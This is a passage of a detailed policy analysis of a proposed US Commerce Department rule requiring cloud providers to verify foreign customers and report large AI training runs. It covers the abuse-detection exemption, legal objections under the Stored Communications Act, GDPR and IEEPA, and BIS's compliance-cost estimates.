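Exempt providers would still have had to report foreign AI training. BIS cited powers in both executive orders to exempt providers from identity checks, but none to exempt them from these reports. The reports would have had to name the customer and its beneficial owners, so even an exempt provider would have needed identity information from a foreign customer training a reportable model.

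### Identity at sign-up and behavior during use

A CIP is meant to deter hackers by checking who they are, or at least to collect useful records about them, while an ADP is meant to detect them from how they use their accounts.

Suppose a dental practice in Ohio rented a server two years ago and has hardly used it since. A hacker abroad buys the password and logs in through an American internet address. The account passes an identity check because the customer on file is a real American business. Within an hour, it starts twenty new servers and probes thousands of other companies' machines for weaknesses. A provider that monitors behavior has good reason to suspend the account.

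Misuse that produces little activity is harder to catch this way. Some hackers rent a server only to relay traffic, so that an attack from abroad seems to come from inside the United States. The server may sit idle for weeks and then pass along a little data. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group, which was made up mostly of cloud providers, said that attackers now spread their work over several clouds and that "workloads are very light and hard to detect" (*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, 2025). A strict identity check might stop some of these customers before they do anything. The two methods miss different attackers, which is a reason to combine them.

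Providers already combine identity checks with monitoring for abuse to some extent. According to Kelly and Saade, they compare a new customer's internet address, location, email domain and payment details. If something looks wrong, a provider may ask the customer to turn off a virtual private network, and some may ask to see a government identity document on camera. In rare cases, they pay another company for a full identity check. Later, they look especially closely at new accounts, long-inactive accounts, and accounts that resemble ones they have closed. An ADP could therefore include identity checks, but only for customers who seemed risky.

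The exemption would have been less useful to investigators, because an exempt provider would not have had to keep the identity records a CIP requires. A provider with a good ADP might have stopped more attacks but still had only an email address to give the police about the ones it missed. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that Executive Order 13984 also aimed to fill this gap in investigations, but they consider keeping hackers off American networks the more compelling goal.

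i2Coalition doubted that providers could spot AI training, but it also said they have extensive experience detecting fraud and abuse. Both can be true, because a provider can notice a burst of outgoing attack traffic or a stolen credit card without knowing what program a customer is running.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's study

While the proposal was still open for comment, the Institute for Security and Technology began studying the exemption with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share information about attacks. In April 2024 the Institute asked BIS to "flip" the presumption and make an ADP the normal route instead of the exception. It made three requests to help providers choose that route.

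The institute first asked BIS to pause the CIP deadline for any provider making a good-faith effort to build an ADP. Providers would probably have had a year to set up a CIP, and building an ADP could take longer, especially if it depended on a new consortium. If the effort failed, the provider would then get its year to build a CIP. This is reasonable, but the institute proposed no limit on the length of the pause. Without one, a provider could have gone for years with neither program in place.

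The institute also wanted BIS to define the minimum elements of an ADP and to give a provider a reasonable chance to fix problems before losing its exemption. Without these assurances, it expected some providers to choose a CIP simply because the result was more predictable.

Kelly and Saade published the institute's full study in February 2025, after a year of meetings. They repeated the requests for more time and due process, and concluded that checking identity mainly at enrollment would not reduce risk enough to justify its high cost. They recommended managing risk for as long as an account exists. They also wanted the consortium to start with American cloud providers of all sizes, then admit reputable foreign providers and security companies. Government agencies would exchange information with the consortium but would not be standing members.

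Their most technical recommendation was federated learning, which lets companies train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Each provider would train a copy of an abuse-detection model on its own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The server would combine the changes from all providers and send back an improved model. A provider could then recognize a pattern that hackers had used only on a competitor's servers.

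Most of the evidence for this comes from other problems. Kelly and Saade cite experiments by Khramtsova and colleagues on detecting malicious web addresses, in which collaboration improved detection by 8 to 15 percent on average. Kelly and Saade report no trial on cloud accounts. They also leave some hard questions to the consortium, such as how providers that organize their records differently would train one model and how to stop a hostile member from corrupting it with false data.

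The study includes a list of eight best practices, which could have served as the minimum elements the institute had asked BIS to define. The list covers terms of service, abuse reports from outsiders, government data requests, risk checks on new accounts, procedures for handling abuse, anonymous payment, resellers and cooperation with other companies. Several providers in the working group had drafted the list before the study began, and Microsoft partly funded the project. Their involvement was useful because providers know the most about abuse on their systems, but the study is not independent confirmation that their preferred approach works. It also did not compare abuse rates at providers using different methods.

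### Objections to the application process

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA both preferred ADPs to identity checks, as had NSTAC, whose task was to study voluntary actions by industry. But CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* pointed out that the proposal set no deadline for deciding on an exemption and provided no notice before revocation, no right of appeal and no grace period after a refusal. CCIA predicted that many companies, unable to count on getting or keeping an exemption, would spend their money on a CIP they thought ineffective.

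| Question | Proposed rule | What commenters wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long could Commerce take to decide? | No deadline | A set timeline (BSA, i2Coalition) |
| Would an applicant need a CIP while it waited? | No exception for applicants | Exemption until Commerce decides (BSA); a pause while the provider builds its ADP (Institute for Security and Technology) |
| What would a provider have to do to qualify? | General criteria | Minimum elements (Institute for Security and Technology); existing standards (BSA); examples of red flags and adequate reseller arrangements (i2Coalition) |
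| When could Commerce withdraw an exemption? | "At any time" | Only with a chance to fix problems (Institute for Security and Technology) or to appeal (i2Coalition) |

These criticisms are mostly fair. BIS might have needed to act quickly if an exempt provider became a base for serious attacks, but it could have kept an emergency power for such cases and given notice in all others.

i2Coalition had a deeper objection. It argued that an ADP would probably be more burdensome than a CIP and might require the same identity data, since one of the listed red flags was suspicious personal information. A provider would have to collect such information before it could find it suspicious. The text gives this only as an example, though, so a provider that collected little could have argued that the flag was irrelevant to its accounts. It could not have known whether Commerce would agree. The coalition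 gave no cost figures for an ADP, but its claim is plausible for a small host that would have to build a detection system from scratch.

Amazon Web Services complained about diverted resources, according to Friedman, and Microsoft asked for less data collection. Both positions suggest support for the ADP exemption, but neither is an endorsement of section 7.306 as drafted. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, proposed something more specific, a "self-serve exemption". A provider would qualify by meeting published standards, such as cybersecurity certifications from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), without a formal application. Commerce could check compliance when it chose.

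BSA's plan would have been quick and cheap to run. But ISO's best-known security certificate covers how a company protects its own information, and a host could do that very well and still be slow to act when its customers attack other people. The plan would also have needed a standard for handling abuse.

### Who would have judged an ADP, and by what measure

The Secretary of Commerce would have decided each application after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed five things to evaluate: whether the program suited the provider's products, whether its handling of red flags was "sufficiently robust", whether it oversaw resellers effectively, how far it cooperated with law enforcement, and whether it took part in joint efforts.

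The proposal did not require providers to report measured results such as response times, so Commerce could have approved a well-written program at a company that took three weeks to answer abuse complaints. Providers would have had to send Commerce yearly updates on their programs, but these would not have had to include abuse figures.

Commerce would also have had few people to check whether the programs worked as documented. i2Coalition noted that the proposal estimated that two full-time employees would monitor compliance with the whole rule. Even if the rule affected only 25 providers, BIS's lowest estimate, two people could not have tested many detection systems in depth.

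It is unclear whether Commerce could still have audited exempt providers. Paragraph (b) of section 7.306 released them from the CIP and its reporting requirements. Paragraph (e) also released them from section 7.305, which let Commerce assess compliance and request audits. If paragraph (e) prevailed over paragraph (b), a provider could have avoided those audits by promising to run its own anti-abuse program.

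The main penalty for a poor ADP would have been losing the exemption. BIS's examples of violations include missing CIPs and unreported AI training, but not failed ADPs. A provider that lost its exemption would have been in breach immediately, because it would have had no CIP. Officials might have hesitated to revoke the exemption of a hyperscaler with a huge number of customers, especially over a fault it could fix in a month. The due process that industry wanted could therefore have made enforcement easier by giving Commerce a milder first step.

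The industry's preferred route was enforceable in principle, but the draft did not provide the means to enforce it. Some of the practices Kelly and Saade list, such as refusing prepaid cards and most cryptocurrency payments, would be easy to check. They also recommend that providers set their own metrics for reducing abuse and keep measuring their performance. Commerce could have gone further and required every exempt provider to report the same few figures, such as the time it took to respond to a credible complaint and how often abusers returned after it closed their accounts. A simple count of abusive accounts would be a poor measure, because a provider that looks harder will find more of them. Auditors could also have opened test accounts, imitated an attack in a controlled setting and checked whether the provider noticed.

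### Large providers and small hosts

BIS tried to accommodate small companies by requiring an ADP to fit a provider's size and complexity. The consortium would also have shared tools and expertise with them. Small hosts might gain the most from a shared detection model, since they see too few attacks to train a good one on their own.

Hyperscalers would still have had a considerable advantage. They already have abuse teams, detection software and years of records, so their applications would mostly have described existing work. A host with fifteen employees might have had to buy or build much of this first, without knowing whether Commerce would approve the result, so it would probably have chosen a CIP instead. A foreign customer could then have found it easier to open an account with a hyperscaler than with the small host, which would have had to verify the customer's identity and ask about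 its owners.

Resellers were in an even weaker position. i2Coalition wanted a provider's exemption to cover all its resellers, but the proposal required a separate finding for each foreign reseller. Resellers typically cannot see what customers do on the servers, so Kelly and Saade expected that a reseller wanting an ADP would need its supplier to run the monitoring as a service. A small web host reselling a hyperscaler's servers might therefore have depended on that hyperscaler, a competitor, for its exemption.

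## Privacy, government access to customer records and legal authority

A provider with an approved anti-abuse program would have been exempt from the identity checks but not from reporting AI training. Its reports would have had to give the Commerce Department a customer's details without a subpoena or court order. Privacy groups and cloud firms argued that a much older federal law made this illegal.

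### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies may tell the government about people whose data they hold. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) based its legal case on this law, starting with whom it covers. The Act applies to any "remote computing service", defined as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. The proposed rule described infrastructure as a service in similar terms, so the Act would also have covered most of the firms the rule would have regulated.

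Section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, forbids these providers to knowingly give any governmental entity, which includes Commerce, a record or other information about a customer, whether American or foreign. It leaves them much freer to share records with private companies. A foreign reseller could therefore have reported a training run to its American supplier, but the supplier would have faced this ban when forwarding the report to Commerce.

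CDT argued that none of the Act's exceptions applied. A provider may disclose records with the customer's consent, for example, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury. The "national emergency" behind the proposed rule was a legal status dating from 2015, and a foreign company renting chips does not put anyone in immediate danger. The Act also has no general exception for disclosures that another law requires. Congress wrote a specific exception for reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which suggests that it expected mandatory reporting to need its own exception.

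A companion section of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out the legal process by which the government can compel a provider to hand over information. The process depends on the kind of record.

| Information in an AI training report | Process the Act would ordinarily require |
| --- | --- |
| Name, address, telephone number, means of payment | At least a subpoena |
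| IP addresses and login times | A subpoena, or possibly a court order (CDT) |
| Size of the training run, type of chip, security practices | Probably a court order, since these are not basic subscriber details |

To get a court order, the government must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A rule that requires the same report on every foreign developer of a large model can't meet that test, because there is usually no investigation. A provider would have risked penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for not reporting and lawsuits from its customers for reporting.

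### How strong the argument is

Commerce could have argued that IEEPA gave it enough authority, since the statute lets the President require reports on the transactions it covers. The proposal did not include this argument, but CDT answered it in advance, saying that a general emergency statute cannot override a detailed one about customer records. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, nine years after IEEPA, which supports CDT's case.

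In June 2024, after the comment period had closed, the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A judge would then have had to decide how the two laws fit together without deferring to Commerce's interpretation.

The argument had support beyond civil-liberties groups. The Software & Information Industry Association made it too, and CDT cited an article by Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, and Richard Salgado, a former Justice Department and Google official. The Act was still in force two years later, when Pell and Salgado (2026) objected in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that it lets the government obtain some private content without a warrant. At least one critic of the AI reports therefore considered the Act's standard too weak, and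 the reports would have failed to meet even that standard.

This is probably the strongest legal objection anyone raised, but it would remove only the AI reporting duty in section 7.308. CDT accepted that keeping records on customers did not violate the Act. It may have conceded slightly too much, because providers would have had to send Commerce yearly certificates that listed their foreign resellers, who are also their customers, and gave details of unverified foreign accounts. Commerce might have needed legal process for some of that information as well.

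CDT asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures or limit them to firms outside the Act. The second option would have left section 7.308 applying to very few providers, because the Act covers most public cloud services. BSA's proposal that customers file their own reports was more promising, because the Act restricts what providers disclose but lets customers describe their own work. Providers could instead have added a consent clause to their contracts, but a court might doubt consent that the government had told providers to require.

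Under a third option, providers would send Commerce an anonymous notice that a large AI training run had taken place, and Commerce would then subpoena the customer's name. But even an anonymous notice might count as information about a customer, and Commerce would have needed a statute authorizing the subpoena. Both this plan and BSA's would also have needed a change to Executive Order 14110, which required providers to file the reports and name the customer.

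SIIA's second statutory objection was to the logging of IP addresses. Federal law generally requires a court order to use a "pen register", a device or program that records who is contacting whom. This objection is weaker than the first because the same law lets providers record such information to run their services and protect users from abuse, and most providers probably log IP addresses already. A rule that required logging purely for the government's benefit would be more vulnerable to the objection. BIS could have reduced that risk by requiring providers to keep only the logs they already made for security.

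### Records that stay with the provider

Identity checks raise a different privacy problem because providers would hold the records. The Global Network Initiative warned that these "troves of customer data" would attract both government orders and hackers. It rejected the idea that cybersecurity depends on collecting personal information and urged caution for the sake of civil-society organizations and marginalized people around the world.

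Under the proposal, an American provider hosting a website for an activist abroad would have had to keep the activist's verified name, home or business address and login history. Anyone who obtained the file could identify the activist and perhaps work out where they had been. CCIA feared that other governments would copy the rule and use their own versions against dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. An American precedent would make it easier for them to do so.

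The proposal would have required providers to use encryption or other methods to protect customer records from outsiders and from employees who didn't need to see them. Providers could still have shared threat information with other providers and with industry groups. These measures would have lowered the risk of a breach, but collecting the records would still have created some risk.

CCIA also said the proposal was inconsistent with the Justice Department's work, begun in March 2024, on rules to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data away from hostile countries. The association said Commerce was about to make companies collect more of the same data.

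The Consumer Choice Center made the broadest constitutional claims. The title of its filing warns of a threat to online free speech, but the text is mostly about breaches and government power. A fuller free-speech argument would start from the Supreme Court's 1995 decision protecting anonymous political leaflets, because someone who wants to publish anonymously may not trust a hosting company to keep their identity secret. But the rule would have left writers anonymous to their readers, and foreigners living abroad probably couldn't rely on the First Amendment. The argument is strongest for Americans whom a cautious provider asked for identity documents.

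The group also argued that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the guarantee of due process. Precedent is mostly against the group. The Supreme Court upheld record-keeping and reporting duties for banks in 1974, and two years later it held that customers had no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records. The Court has since protected long-term location records from mobile phones, so the older cases don't fully settle the constitutional question. Privacy groups had a much better chance with arguments based on the Stored Communications Act, which protects records that the Constitution may not.

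The Consumer Choice Center was more persuasive about the exemption for providers with their own anti-abuse programs. Commerce would have counted "voluntary cooperation" with law enforcement in a provider's favor. The cooperation had to be consistent with other laws, so the proposal did not authorize illegal disclosures. But a company that wanted an exemption would have had a reason to cooperate whenever the law left it a choice. BIS could have removed this pressure by dropping cooperation from the list of factors.

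### How much data, and for how long

The Center for Democracy & Technology also warned that the proposal would lead providers to collect more identity documents from Americans. It argued that a driver's license doesn't prove someone is a "U.S. person", because foreign visitors can get one. It expected providers to demand passports, green cards or birth certificates instead, and many to keep copies to show an auditor.

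The proposed rule's definition of a U.S. person included anyone located in the United States, so evidence of an American address might have been enough for a customer living there. The concern about having to prove citizenship is more realistic for a citizen abroad, such as a journalist in Istanbul, who would have needed other evidence. CDT wanted BIS to specify acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy documents promptly after confirming a customer's status. That would have hindered investigators little, since the rule was not meant to build files on Americans.

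CDT asked for a shorter list of data on foreigners and a shorter retention period. The proposed rule would have required providers to keep records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. If a customer rented a server for five years and then closed the account, the provider would have had to keep the first day's login record for seven years. BIS could have let providers delete old login records on a rolling basis and keep only the basic identity record for the full period.

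### European privacy law

The designer in Lyon also has rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can apply to American companies that serve people in Europe. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. CDT and CCIA saw a conflict between these requirements and the proposed US rule's fixed list of data.

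Commenters had raised European law in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in one sentence that it had sought to make the proposal consistent with national and international obligations, either because the requested information was not protected or because the need to collect it fell within relevant exemptions. It did not say which information it considered unprotected or which exemptions it meant.

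The first half of this answer is true of a company's registration details, because the GDPR protects individuals, but it is wrong about much of the list. A person's name, home address and email address are personal data, and IP addresses often are too. The rule would also have required the details of individual beneficial owners, so business accounts would have raised the same problem.

The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if that obligation comes from the EU or one of its member states. A company could instead claim a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. It would have to weigh that interest against the customer's rights, and the claim is easier to defend for a suspicious account than for every foreign customer. For disclosures to foreign authorities, the GDPR generally requires an international agreement or another recognized ground for the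 transfer, and Commerce identified neither.

SIIA feared that automatic reports to the Commerce Department would raise doubts about the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the department had recently helped to negotiate. The framework replaced the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that had let companies send personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, after an Austrian complained that American law gave his Facebook data too little protection. The AI reports would have covered few people, so they might not have been enough by themselves to invalidate the new framework, but they would have given a challenger a useful example.

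A conflict with European law would have forced companies to choose which law to break, but it would not by itself have made the rule invalid in an American court. Commerce's failure to explain its answer, however, could have supported a claim that it had not adequately considered the problem. Requiring shorter retention and less login data would have reduced the conflict. The AI reports would probably have needed an agreement with the EU. CCIA also pointed to sixteen American states with general privacy laws, but those laws were less of an obstacle because a valid federal rule overrides conflicting state laws.

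### Foreign interests and American customers

Commerce also needed authority from Congress to issue the rule. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A server account rented to a company in Lagos fits that description fairly easily.

i2Coalition and CCIA objected that the rule would also reach purely American dealings. A provider could not know which customers were foreign without questioning everyone, so an Ohio dentist renting from a Virginia company would have had to supply information too. Both associations cited a 1981 Supreme Court decision, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, for the principle that IEEPA does not cover transactions without a foreign interest.

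This argument is stronger against the preamble's statement that providers would collect the minimum data from "all prospective customers" than against the basic duty to check foreigners. American banks screen all their customers against sanctions lists that mostly target foreigners, because they have no other way to find the people listed. A court could view a short question about nationality or location the same way, but a duty to collect and keep a full file on an American customer would be harder to defend.

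BIS could have fixed this defect by limiting what providers had to ask Americans. i2Coalition proposed letting providers treat a customer as American based on any one of a US internet address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement. It also wanted to exempt mass-market products. Those changes would have answered most of the legal objection, but a hacker could have passed the test by falsely claiming to be American.

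The proposal's purpose also raised a legal question, mainly about the AI reports. The President may use IEEPA's powers only against the threat that prompted the declared emergency, in this case malicious hacking. Identity checks on server customers are obviously connected to that threat, but a report about a foreign company training a medical chatbot is much less so, and the connection weakens as the definition of a reportable model gets vaguer. BIS could have strengthened its position by limiting the reports to models with a demonstrated ability to help with hacking, though providers would have had trouble identifying those models.

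The authority line in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal lists Executive Order 13984 and an earlier order on technology supply chains, but not Executive Order 14110, which the AI reporting requirement was meant to carry out. The omission looks like a drafting slip that BIS could have fixed by adding a few words.

### The exception for information

IEEPA also forbids the President to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the movement of information or informational materials across borders. CCIA said Congress meant this limit to apply whatever the format or means of transmission. The preamble named content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as services the rule would cover, and all three move information or help people find it.

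i2Coalition argued that the rule would regulate information indirectly by making these services more expensive for foreigners. Taken that far, the exception would block almost any regulation of an internet company. But courts have taken it seriously. In 2020 Commerce tried to stop American firms from providing hosting and content delivery to the video app TikTok, and a federal court in Washington blocked the ban, partly because it probably violated this exception. i2Coalition cited the case, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, on a different point.

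A ban on serving a platform interferes with information more than an identity check does. The TikTok decision would therefore be most useful against the rule's special measures, which could have closed American cloud accounts for everyone in a foreign country, including newspapers. The argument is weak against ordinary checks on rented servers and stronger against checks on content delivery networks and proxies.

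Better drafting could have removed much of the legal risk. i2Coalition suggested covering only software that can harm other systems and that the customer fully controls, which would have excluded proxies. BIS could also have exempted news and other publishing from any special measure against a whole country. BIS would have needed a better explanation to keep proxies in the rule on the grounds that hackers hide behind them, and it might still have lost in court.

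### What the tariff decision changed

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling does not cover identity checks. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* describes the opinion as separating the power to regulate from the power to tax. Requiring a company to check its customers is regulation in the ordinary sense, and the cloud rule would not have imposed a tax. A challenger could still cite the decision to show that the Court won't accept a broad reading of IEEPA merely because a president has declared an emergency.

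The justices disagreed about the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive branch makes decisions of great economic or political importance. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Venable expects the ruling to influence how lower courts treat claims of agency power. CCIA had already relied in 2024 on an earlier major questions case, which stopped a federal vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. But checks on cloud customers are much less significant than tariffs on most of the country's trade, so the doctrine would probably have added little to a legal challenge unless Commerce used its special measures against a major economy.

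### Setting the AI threshold without public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires agencies to invite public comment on rules. An agency may skip this step for an "interpretive rule", which only explains what an existing law or regulation means. BIS planned to set the technical conditions for AI reports through such a rule.

i2Coalition argued that these would not really be interpretations. The conditions would decide who had to report and who faced penalties, and the underlying words were too vague to yield a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security had itself described its future determinations as "binding", which a challenger would certainly have quoted.

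The coalition aptly cites *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which concerned a regulation requiring strong enclosures for animals. Officials interpreted this as requiring an eight-foot fence around lions and tigers. A federal appeals court ruled that they should have asked for public comment first, because nothing in the regulation supported choosing eight feet over another reasonable height. Similarly, nothing in the phrase "technical parameters of concern" supports choosing 10^26 operations over another reasonable number.

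The government could have replied that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules involving a "foreign affairs function" from the comment requirement. Agencies often rely on this exemption for sanctions, but courts disagree about how far it extends, and it applies less clearly to a reporting duty for American companies. Without the exemption, the coalition would probably have won.

A successful legal challenge would have invalidated the threshold and left no workable test for when providers had to report. BIS could easily have avoided this by putting an initial number in the proposed rule and inviting comments on it. Updating the number would have taken longer, perhaps several months each time, but BIS could have kept a faster procedure for emergencies.

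i2Coalition also called the whole rule "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for a decision without adequate reasons. Its best target was the definition of an IaaS product, since the preamble contradicted the text. It cited *Hikvision USA v. FCC*, an April 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court faulted the communications regulator for failing to give "comprehensible guidance" on the meaning of "critical infrastructure". The court rejected that definition but upheld most of the regulator's restrictions on Chinese equipment. A similar result here would have sent BIS back to rewrite section 7.301, which it could have done.

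The coalition's complaint about evidence would have been harder to fix, because rewording the rule would not produce data on whether identity checks reduce hacking. Judges allow agencies to make predictions, especially about national security, but BIS would still have had to explain why it disagreed with the presidential advisory committee that had doubted the checks four months before the proposal. The proposal contained little to support such an explanation.

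### Where privacy groups and cloud firms parted

Privacy groups and industry agreed most closely on the AI reports. Both wanted the government to use legal process and warned that foreign customers would distrust American clouds. Some of this agreement reflects shared membership, since the Global Network Initiative includes technology companies.

CDT supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American infrastructure and asked for changes to the rule, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to revise or rescind the order behind the identity checks.

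The anti-abuse programs that industry preferred also involved monitoring customers' behavior and sharing signs of abuse between companies. This suits providers that want to avoid collecting passports, but customers may mind years of monitoring more than showing a document once. CDT's filing focused on what companies would have to collect, keep and hand over, and did not endorse the alternative.

Cloud firms and AI developers also had different interests in BSA's plan to have developers report to their own governments. The plan would have spared cloud firms from reporting on their customers and largely avoided problems under the Stored Communications Act, but it would not have helped a developer that feared its own government.

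## Compliance costs and the risk of losing foreign customers

Providers would have had to pay staff to comply with the proposed rule, and they might have lost some foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that compliance would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. It did not estimate lost sales, which could have been the larger cost.

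### How BIS reached its figures

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated compliance costs for seven tasks, multiplying the number of firms likely to do each one by hours and wages. Its high estimate is more than 600 times its low one, mostly because the high estimate covers 1,837 firms, nearly all of them telecommunications resellers, while the low one covers 25.

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year | What the high estimate assumes |
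| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 | 12 hours per firm, once |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 | 80 hours per firm, once |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 | 1,000 new accounts per firm |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 | Three updates a year, 104 hours each |
| Certifying the CIP | $34,580 | $6,644,429 | 29 hours per firm |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 | 130 hours at three-quarters of firms, once |
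| Handling reseller and AI reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 | 80 hours at three-quarters of firms |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 | |

The table spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. BIS repeated the calculation at 3 percent, which gives a low total of $270,672 and a high total of $170.9 million. Its published range uses the low total at 3 percent and the high total at 7 percent, but this changes the low end by only about 2 percent.

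A more serious weakness is that BIS counted the time of only two kinds of employee, operations managers at $118 an hour and lawyers at $157. These rates are double the employees' wages, to cover benefits and overhead. BIS left out the cost of engineers to rebuild sign-up pages and the fees of companies that verify identity documents. It did allow plenty of time for paperwork, and in both the low and the high case, keeping the CIP up to date costs more than checking customers.

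### Two thousand checks a year

BIS expected each identity check to take an employee 20 minutes. Its table lists this as 0.3 hours, but the totals match only if the figure is 0.33 hours, which costs $38.94 at $118 an hour. The high estimate is 1,837 firms × 1,000 new accounts × $38.94 = $71,532,780. For the low estimate, BIS assumed that 20 of the 25 providers would need a new program and that each of those would open 100 relevant accounts a year, which gives 20 × 100 × $38.94 = $77,880.

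The low case therefore assumes that the core of the American cloud industry checks 2,000 foreign customers a year, or about two a week at each firm. This isn't plausible for hyperscalers. AWS has long advertised millions of customers, and BIS wrote that four large providers dominate the market. If those four each opened 250,000 foreign accounts a year, together they would spend $38.9 million at the price per check that BIS used, which is 500 times the low figure.

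In its high case, BIS assigned 1,000 accounts to every company, even those that resell telephone service, rent out no servers and would have nobody to check. It probably counted far too few accounts at the largest providers and far too many at these resellers. These errors might partly cancel out, but only by chance.

Both cases leave out existing customers. Executive Order 13984 covered people who already had accounts as well as those opening new ones, so providers could have had a large backlog of customers to verify in the first year. BIS also allowed no separate time for sorting Americans from foreigners. A single corporate customer could also have several owners to verify.

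BIS also estimated that each report on AI training would take an average of 20 minutes. That might be enough time to copy a customer's name and address from a billing system, but not to get answers to the security questions and have a lawyer review them.

This error matters less than it seems if few training runs were reportable. A report that took 100 hours of a lawyer's time would cost $15,700, while a customer performing 10^26 operations might pay well over $100 million for the computing. A much lower reporting threshold could have made the reports a significant expense.

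### The industry's figures

i2Coalition thought BIS had underestimated both the number of firms and the price of a check. It pointed to a Census Bureau category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which contained over 17,000 entities in 2021. For the price, it cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells customer-checking software to banks. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish one.

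The next table shows the yearly cost of checks alone under these assumptions. The last row combines BIS's 1,000 accounts per firm with i2Coalition's number of firms.

| Assumption | Checks per year | At $38.94 each | At $500 each | At $4,500 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, low | 2,000 | $77,880 | $1 million | $9 million |
| BIS, high | 1,837,000 | $71.5 million | $919 million | $8.3 billion |
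| 17,000 firms | 17 million | $662 million | $8.5 billion | $76.5 billion |

At the prices banks pay per check, BIS's high estimate of the number of checks would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion, up from $71.5 million. The bottom right figure in the table is about an eighth of the cloud computing market, which *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts at $600 billion. Providers would automate the check or stop selling small servers to foreigners rather than spend $4,500 to check someone renting a $10 server.

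There are good reasons to doubt that the survey applies to cloud accounts. Fenergo benefits if banks think their current checks are slow and expensive. The survey's staffing figures also suggest that it mostly concerned large corporate clients. According to i2Coalition, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on customer checks, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even a team of 500 doing 4,000 reviews would have about 20 working hours for each, which is more than a bank spends on someone opening a personal account. A bank reviewing a large company may also check where its money comes from and what payments to expect, which the proposed rule did not require of cloud providers.

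Software can compare a passport with a live image in minutes, and the coalition itself expected providers to hire identity-verification companies. BIS's estimate of 20 minutes of staff time may therefore overstate the time needed to check an individual with a passport and understate it for a company with shareholders in three countries. A reliable average would require knowing how many customers of each kind providers have, which neither BIS nor the coalition reported.

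The estimate of 17,000 firms is probably too high, because the category includes data processors whose customers never run their own software. But the category is more relevant than telecommunications resellers, because it includes the web hosts that the rule would have affected. BIS's upper bound of 1,837 was too low because it left out most of those hosts.

### Setting up a program

i2Coalition's most useful evidence may be a member's estimate of the cost of getting started. For a smaller company, setting up a CIP could take at least a year of dedicated engineering work and upwards of $1 million. BIS had allowed 80 hours of an operations manager's time, or $9,440.

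Under BIS's method, $1 million spread over ten years comes to about $133,000 a year. If all 1,837 firms had to pay that, the annual cost would be $244 million, more than BIS's high estimate for all seven tasks combined. This total relies on one unnamed company's estimate, and firms that bought a ready-made service or adopted another provider's program might pay much less. Still, BIS was clearly wrong to leave out engineering costs, since most providers would have had to change their sign-up systems.

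Such fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A host that spends $133,000 a year and gains 1,000 foreign customers pays $133 for each of them, before checking anyone. Spread over 250,000 new foreign customers, the same sum is 53 cents each, although a hyperscaler's system would cost more to build. BIS considered excluding small companies but decided against it because attackers could then use them to reach important networks. That concern is reasonable, since attackers would soon learn which hosts did no checks. Free, approved verification software could have helped small hosts while still requiring them to check their customers.

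### The government's own bill

The Bureau of Industry and Security also miscalculated its own expenses. It expected to receive 500 notifications, each reviewed by two employees who would spend an average of ten hours on it at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the bureau printed $409,200, which would be correct if each employee spent four hours on a notification.

The cost of reviewing the filings is trivial by federal standards, but the hours spent on each one affect how closely anyone would have read it. At four hours each, 1,000 filings would take 4,000 hours, about a year's work for two people. At ten hours each, they would take about five people a year. If all 1,837 firms had filed, reviewing them at the stated ten hours would have cost nearly $3.8 million.

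BIS could have calculated how much damage the rule would need to prevent to cover its costs, even without a dollar figure for its benefits. One serious attack on a large company can cost more than $171.7 million, so under BIS's cost estimate the rule might only have had to stop one or two a year. If the rule cost $8.3 billion a year, BIS would have needed much stronger evidence that identity checks reduce hacking.

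### How the rule might have driven customers away

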